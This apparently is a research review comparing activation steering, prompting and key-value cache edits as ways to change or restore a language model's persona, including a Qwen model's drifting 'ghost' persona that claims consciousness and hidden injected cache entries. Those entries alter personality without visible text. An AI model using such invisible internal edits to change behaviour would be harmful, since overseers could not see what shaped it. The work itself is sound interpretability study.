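The score for comparing steering with prompting is the steering's error divided by the size of the change that the prompt made. A score of 0 means that steering reproduces the prompt's effect, and a score of 1 is no better than not steering. Suppose the prompt raises the projection at four tokens by 8, 1, 1 and 2. Constant steering at 3, the average of these changes, has relative errors of 5/8, 2, 2 and 1/2, which average about 1.3. In Llama 3.2 3B, constant steering at a single layer also scored above 1 at that layer. The score fell below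 1 in later layers, and in the plotted examples, the pattern across tokens became more like the prompt's. Later layers therefore seem to undo some of the unnecessary changes made by steering.

Heyman and Vandeputte's alternative sets the strength from each token's own activation:

h ← h + α·max(0, w·h + b)·v

Here w and b are learned, and a token with a negative w·h + b is not steered. Heyman and Vandeputte tested this on three persona traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. In every condition, they trained the steering to imitate the prompt's activations and applied it to both the question and the reply. The table gives the average trait score out of 100, with the overall steering strength set so that coherence was 80 out of 100.

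| Model | One layer, constant | One layer, by token | All layers, constant | All layers, by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 79.3 | 91.1 | 98.9 | 98.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.0 | 98.8 | 98.9 | 99.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.6 | 83.3 | 96.1 | 96.8 |

Heyman and Vandeputte found that varying the steering strength by token helped in all three models when they steered one layer, but made almost no difference when they steered all layers. They also found little difference between steering only the reply and steering both the question and the reply. Gao and colleagues found much lower limits for steering that includes the prompt, but the two results are compatible because Heyman and Vandeputte adjusted the strength of each method to reach the same coherence.

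### Why steering every token can't show a steady persona

The scores for steering all layers show that a constant push can produce nearly the same behaviour as one that varies from token to token. So if steering every token changes a persona, this doesn't show that the persona is naturally steady at every token. If a character depended only on the first word of each sentence, steering every token would still change it, because those words would be steered too. The last-layer vector in Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a real example, since its effect was concentrated on the first word of the answer.

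Measuring the projection at the steered layer wouldn't help, because the steering has just raised it at every token. Activation capping at every token has a similar problem, although recording which tokens needed correcting would show where the projection had dropped below the limit.

Successfully steering a persona at a single token position doesn't show that its representation is unstable. After that one intervention, the model could re-create the persona at every later token from stored activations or from the text it has written.

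A more informative experiment would steer only the tokens where a persona prompt changes activations most, and compare the effect with that of steering the same number of other tokens at the same strength. If the persona matters equally at all tokens, both interventions should work about equally well. To test whether the projection lasts, researchers could steer one early token, keep the text fixed, and measure the projection at each later token in a layer above the steered one.

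## Editing the stored keys and values of earlier tokens

When researchers steer an early token, both the stored activations and the words the model then writes can carry the effect forward. Researchers can separate the two at first by editing the key-value cache directly, changing only some of the keys and values stored for earlier tokens while keeping the conversation and the weights the same. If the model's first word changes, the stored activations must be responsible. From the second word on, the new text can also contribute.

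A cache edit is also more contained than steering, which changes a token's keys and values in every layer above the steered one. Editing a token's stored key and value in layer 20 doesn't change its entries in layer 21, because the model has already computed them. Only tokens that the model processes after the edit can attend to the changed entries.

### One attention head before and after an edit

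Suppose a head at the current token attends to two earlier tokens, one from the ghost's reply and one from the user's message. The ghost token has an unscaled attention weight of 3 and a value that measures 2 along the assistant direction. The user token has a weight of 1 and a value of 6. These are the head's outputs after different edits to the ghost token:

| Edit | Weight | Value | Output along the assistant direction |
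|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | (3 × 2 + 1 × 6) / 4 = 3 |
| Value only | 3 | 4 | (3 × 4 + 1 × 6) / 4 = 4.5 |
| Key only | 1 | 2 | (1 × 2 + 1 × 6) / 2 = 4 |
| Both | 1 | 4 | (1 × 4 + 1 × 6) / 2 = 5 |

Editing the ghost token's value changes what it contributes. Editing its key changes how much attention it receives, and here that alone moves the output towards the assistant. Editing both could therefore bring the assistant back partly by making the model attend less to the ghost's replies.

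### Editing the ghost's replies

Beckmann and Butlin edited the cached keys and values in the conversation where Qwen 3 32B comes to claim that it is conscious. They prefilled the model with the conversation, then steered the cached keys and values by about 15% along the Assistant Axis, towards the assistant. They changed only the entries for the assistant's tokens in layers 32 to 47 of 64.

They then asked "who are you?" ten times with each cache. The model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time with the original cache and a "language model" every time with the edited one. They also asked 12 questions about subjective experience, AI morality and safety, and collected ten answers to each. A judge model scored the answers from 0 (fully the assistant) to 9 (fully the conscious-sounding character). The average fell from 5.5 to 2.1, and the answers to all 12 questions shifted.

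This is strong evidence that editing stored activations can change a persona without changing the text. The ghost's lines were all still in the context, and the user's later tokens kept the keys and values that the model had computed while attending to the unedited ghost replies. A result of ten out of ten against none is unlikely to be chance, although all the answers come from one conversation.

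Beckmann and Butlin also conclude that the model normally reconstructs its persona at least partly by attending to past persona activations. They argue that the edit should have no effect if the model reconstructs the persona from other cues in the context. But the edit can have an effect even if the model doesn't normally use the stored persona. Suppose the ghost token's value has no component along the assistant direction, and the model works out the persona from the words alone. If the edit adds 4 to that component, a head that gives the token three quarters of its attention will output 3 more along the assistant direction, and later layers may respond as they would to ordinary steering.

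This indirect steering could be quite strong. Suppose activations have a length of 100 and the edit adds 15 along the axis to each assistant token's activation. If 60% of the current token's attention goes to those tokens, and each attention layer passes on a tenth of what it reads along the axis, the edit contributes 15 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.9 per layer. Over 16 layers the total is 14.4, almost as much as adding 15 directly to the current token.

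The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the stored activations normally sustain the persona. It does make retrieval more plausible, because the attention heads passed on this direction, which they might not have done. It is also hard to say how much of the persona's lingering effect the edit removed without knowing how the model scores on these questions without the conversation. The edit removed 62% of the difference if the default assistant scores 0, or 76% if it scores 1.

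The paper compares the edited cache only with the unedited one and refers readers to an online repository for more baselines. These controls would matter most:

| Control | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Random directions, with edits of equal size | whether any disturbance to the cache brings back the default assistant |
| The same edit at the user's tokens | whether the ghost's own tokens have a special role |
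| An edit towards another character, such as a pirate | whether the model follows the direction or falls back on its default |
| Keys alone and values alone | whether the model reads a different persona or attends less to the ghost |
| Other conversations, personas and models | how general the effect is |

The comparison with random directions is especially important because the edit pushed the model towards its default persona, and an edit that only damaged the record of the ghost might also make the model call itself a language model. Berg and Kaiser found that random directions had a much smaller effect than their valence direction, but their model was choosing between two zones and had no default to return to. The random edits should also match the original edit in size, measured in the keys and values, because two equally long changes to the residual stream can change the keys and values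 by very different amounts.

### Swapping the caches of two characters

One could estimate what stored activations normally contribute by replacing them with those the same model computes for the same words under another persona. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) came close to this with Llama 3.1 8B in *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression*. One system prompt defined Nurse Reyes, a terse and deadpan emergency-room veteran, and the other defined Priya, an anxious and apologetic coding bootcamp graduate. In every run, the user asked why their sourdough starter had died.

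The researchers ran the model as Priya and recorded its cache at every step. They then ran it as the nurse and kept overwriting its cache with Priya's, either in all layers or in one band of layers. They counted phrases typical of Priya, such as "um", "oh no" and "bootcamp", in ten replies of up to 50 tokens. They also measured whether the activations at layer 28 were closer to the nurse's average (negative numbers) or to Priya's (positive numbers).

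This first version changes the words as well as the persona, because Priya's cache contains entries for her own reply. In a second version, the researchers therefore had the model process the same generated tokens under both system prompts, then replaced the nurse's entries for those tokens with Priya's.

| Layers replaced (of 32) | Priya phrases per 100 words | Distinct words as a share of all words | Layer 28, Priya's own reply | Layer 28, same generated tokens |
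|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 0.3 | 0.85 | −1.38 | −1.09 |
| 9–20 | 15.5 | 0.77 | +3.83 | +3.60 |
| 21–31 | 10.5 | 0.39 | +4.09 | +2.42 |
| All | 24.8 | 0.65 | +3.96 | +2.83 |

The phrase counts and the shares of distinct words come from the first version. Replacing the keys and values in the middle layers made the model sound like Priya with relatively little repetition, while replacing those in the late layers or the whole cache produced text such as "oh, oh, oh". An unmodified Priya used about 17.5 of these phrases per 100 words near the start of a reply, so the count of 24.8 probably reflects repetition rather than a stronger persona. Replacing the keys and values in the early layers had almost no effect, which fits the evidence that attention in the middle layers brings the persona to the current token.

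In the middle layers, the shift towards Priya was almost as large with the same generated tokens as with her own reply. This version addresses two weaknesses of the ghost experiment. Neither character is the default assistant, so the model can't have become Priya by falling back on its default. And the model itself computes the replacement activations when it plays Priya, so their strength is natural. Shuffling the nurse's own cache entries led to almost none of Priya's phrases, so disturbing the cache isn't enough to produce Priya.

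However, the two system prompts still differed. It is unclear from the description whether the swap in the second version also covered the prompts' entries. If it did, the model could have drawn on Priya's instructions there, and the reply's entries might have added little. Swapping only the reply's entries would settle this. The evidence about behaviour is also limited, because "um" and "oh no" can appear in any text that is breaking down. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this and base their main conclusions on the internal measurements. They studied only one question and one pair of characters, chosen because the two were unusually far apart.

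Mixing the two caches in the middle layers had a disproportionately small effect. A mixture of 25% Priya and 75% nurse produced 0.6 Priya phrases per 100 words, and an equal mixture produced 3.2, compared with 15.5 for full replacement. A moderate change to the stored activations may therefore change the text only slightly.

Sun and colleagues turned to the cache because steering a single layer didn't seem to last. When they pushed the activations after layer 24 or 28 towards Priya, the activations at that layer had moved back by almost exactly the same amount by the next token. The simpler explanation is that a change after layer 28 can reach layer 28 at the next token only through the words the model generates. Sun and colleagues instead describe the model as restoring its original state, but on the simpler explanation there was nothing to restore. The result was the same when they let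 the model attend only to the system prompt, as the simpler explanation predicts.

### Editing one stored token

*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) tests how far the influence of one stored token reaches. Belitsky and colleagues wanted small models to reason step by step. They built pairs of prompts, one with worked examples that included the reasoning and one with examples that gave only the answer, and averaged the difference between their keys and values at the last prompt token. For a new question, they added this average difference to the cache at the same position in every layer after prefill. They also appended a neutral token, such as a line break, so that the model would attend to the edited entry before generating any output.

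After this single edit, Llama 3.2 1B's replies averaged 291 tokens instead of 122, and Llama 3.1 8B's averaged 297 instead of 156. Accuracy usually changed much less and sometimes fell. In the 1B model, editing the values worked best at about six times the average difference, although accuracy varied little with the strength of the edit. A single token may need such a large change to match the effect of reasoning examples, which normally influence the model through many tokens.

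Their experiment on styles of reasoning is more relevant to personas. They used examples written in five styles to make one edit per style, and tested each edit on 20 questions with a 360-million-parameter model. The replies had the intended structure 95% of the time for numbered steps and for chains of cause and effect, and 90% for analogies, but only 35% for stating a strategy and then carrying it out, and 15% for annotated deductions.

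Some of these styles begin with a distinctive phrase. The analogies all opened with "Just like", and the model could have continued the style from those words alone. The strategy replies all began with "Strategy:", but half of them then repeated that word in a loop, so the edited entry evidently set the opening but didn't reliably sustain the structure. Prefix Steering has the same ambiguity. A persona that lasted for a whole reply after one edit would therefore not show that the model kept retrieving it from the edited token.

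### Scaling what is already stored

Another kind of edit multiplies the stored values instead of adding a direction to them. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) used it in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* to make models follow the system prompt when the user contradicts it, for example when the system prompt specifies an answer in English and the user asks for French.

The V-Steer method first finds the attention heads in which the user's instruction contributes more to the predicted next word than the system's instruction does. In those heads, it multiplies the stored values of the system's instruction by 3.5 and those of the user's by 0.25, and leaves the keys unchanged. Suppose the system's instruction asks for English, with a value of +1, and the user's asks for French, with a value of −1. If a head gives 20% of its attention to the system's instruction and 60% to the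 user's, their contributions add up to 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, which favours French. After the edit, they add up to 0.2 × 3.5 − 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.55, which favours English.

Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters followed the system prompt 4% to 18% of the time before the edit and 70% to 92% of the time after it. Editing all the heads worked slightly better in Llama 3.1 8B, but 0.29% of replies collapsed into repetition instead of 0.02%.

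These instructions concern matters such as the language of the answer, so the results don't show how models store personas. But scaling stored values gives better evidence of what the model normally uses than adding a direction does. Multiplying a stored value of 0 by 3.5 still gives 0, so the edited entries must already have contained something that affects the answer. Zeng and colleagues scale the whole value, though, which includes information about the words as well as anything the model has computed from them.

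An experiment on personas could combine the two approaches by scaling only the part of the ghost's stored values that lies along the Assistant Axis, measured from the average for the same words without the ghost persona. If that average is 8 and the ghost's value is 2, halving the difference gives 5 and removing it gives 8. If the model still called itself a ghost after researchers removed the difference, the stored difference along this axis would not be necessary for that behavior, even if adding a direction worked well.

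### Adding entries that were never in the conversation

Stored keys and values can also give a model a personality that the transcript doesn't describe. In *Memory Inception*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran short descriptions, such as "extraverted", through a model and saved the resulting keys and values. During a conversation, they attached these to a few layers and heads so that the model could attend to them alongside the ordinary cache. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they used 5 of the 48 layers.

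They tested the method on the Big Five personality traits, using a questionnaire with answers from 1 to 5. The score was the change in the intended trait minus the average change in the others. In Llama 3.1 8B, the added entries scored 0.78, compared with 0.65 for a visible prompt and 0.19 for activation steering. In Qwen, the prompt scored highest at 0.36, followed by the added entries at 0.27 and steering at 0.12. A model's answers about its own personality may not match how it behaves, but the added entries also beat steering in open-ended writing.

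In another test, Liu and colleagues changed the requested style partway through a conversation. A judge model scored how much closer the later replies were to the new style than to the old one. In Qwen, replies scored 0.82 with the added entries and 0.44 with a new visible instruction, although the replies with added entries were somewhat lower in quality. In conversations of 24 turns, the scores fell to 0.65 and 0.34. The earlier turns therefore seem to keep the model in its old style, but the cause could be their words, their stored activations or both.

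Adding stored entries in a few layers is evidently enough to change a model's expressed personality. The added entries came from explicit descriptions of a trait, so ordinary replies may not leave similar entries behind. The entries also stayed available at every token, so the experiment can't show whether a persona fades when nothing renews it.

Steering over many turns also fills the cache with altered activations. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) steered Qwen3 8B towards various concepts in 20-turn conversations and kept the cache from turn to turn. With a standard steering method, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept fell from 36% to 10%, because the model got stuck in repetitive loops. The buildup of altered activations in the cache may have contributed to this, but so may the repetitive text in the context. Rebuilding the cache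 without steering before each turn would show how much each contributed.

### The persona while the user is speaking

Beckmann and Butlin concluded from their first experiment that the persona isn't active along the Assistant Axis during the user's turn, and they think stored activations carry it across that turn. This creates a problem for one view they consider, that each persona in a conversation counts as a separate mind. If such a mind exists only while its persona is active, it can't last through the whole conversation.

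One solution is to accept that the persona exists only while the model is writing. In Beckmann and Butlin's words, "the persona speaks but the model listens". In a ten-turn conversation, the ghost would then exist only during ten separate stretches. The other solution is that the persona persists during the user's turn as a readiness to return when the model next replies. Beckmann and Butlin find this more promising and cite the cache experiment in support.

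Their definition also favours the second reading. They define a persona as a stable profile of dispositions, and a disposition can exist while nothing is triggering it, just as a glass is fragile even when nobody is dropping it. But this needs a limit, because the model is also disposed to become a pirate if the user asks for one. A reasonable limit would be to say that a persona persists only if it would answer a neutral message without new prompting. By that standard, the ghost is present during the user's turn and the pirate isn't.

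The argument doesn't depend on the cache experiment. If the model inferred the persona again from the transcript before every reply, the persona would return just as readily, but its return would depend on the transcript and the weights instead of a stored persona. Both explanations predict the same measurements during the user's turn, so more measurements along the Assistant Axis couldn't distinguish between them. If researchers found the assistant's own persona along a different direction at the user's tokens, there might be no gap to explain.
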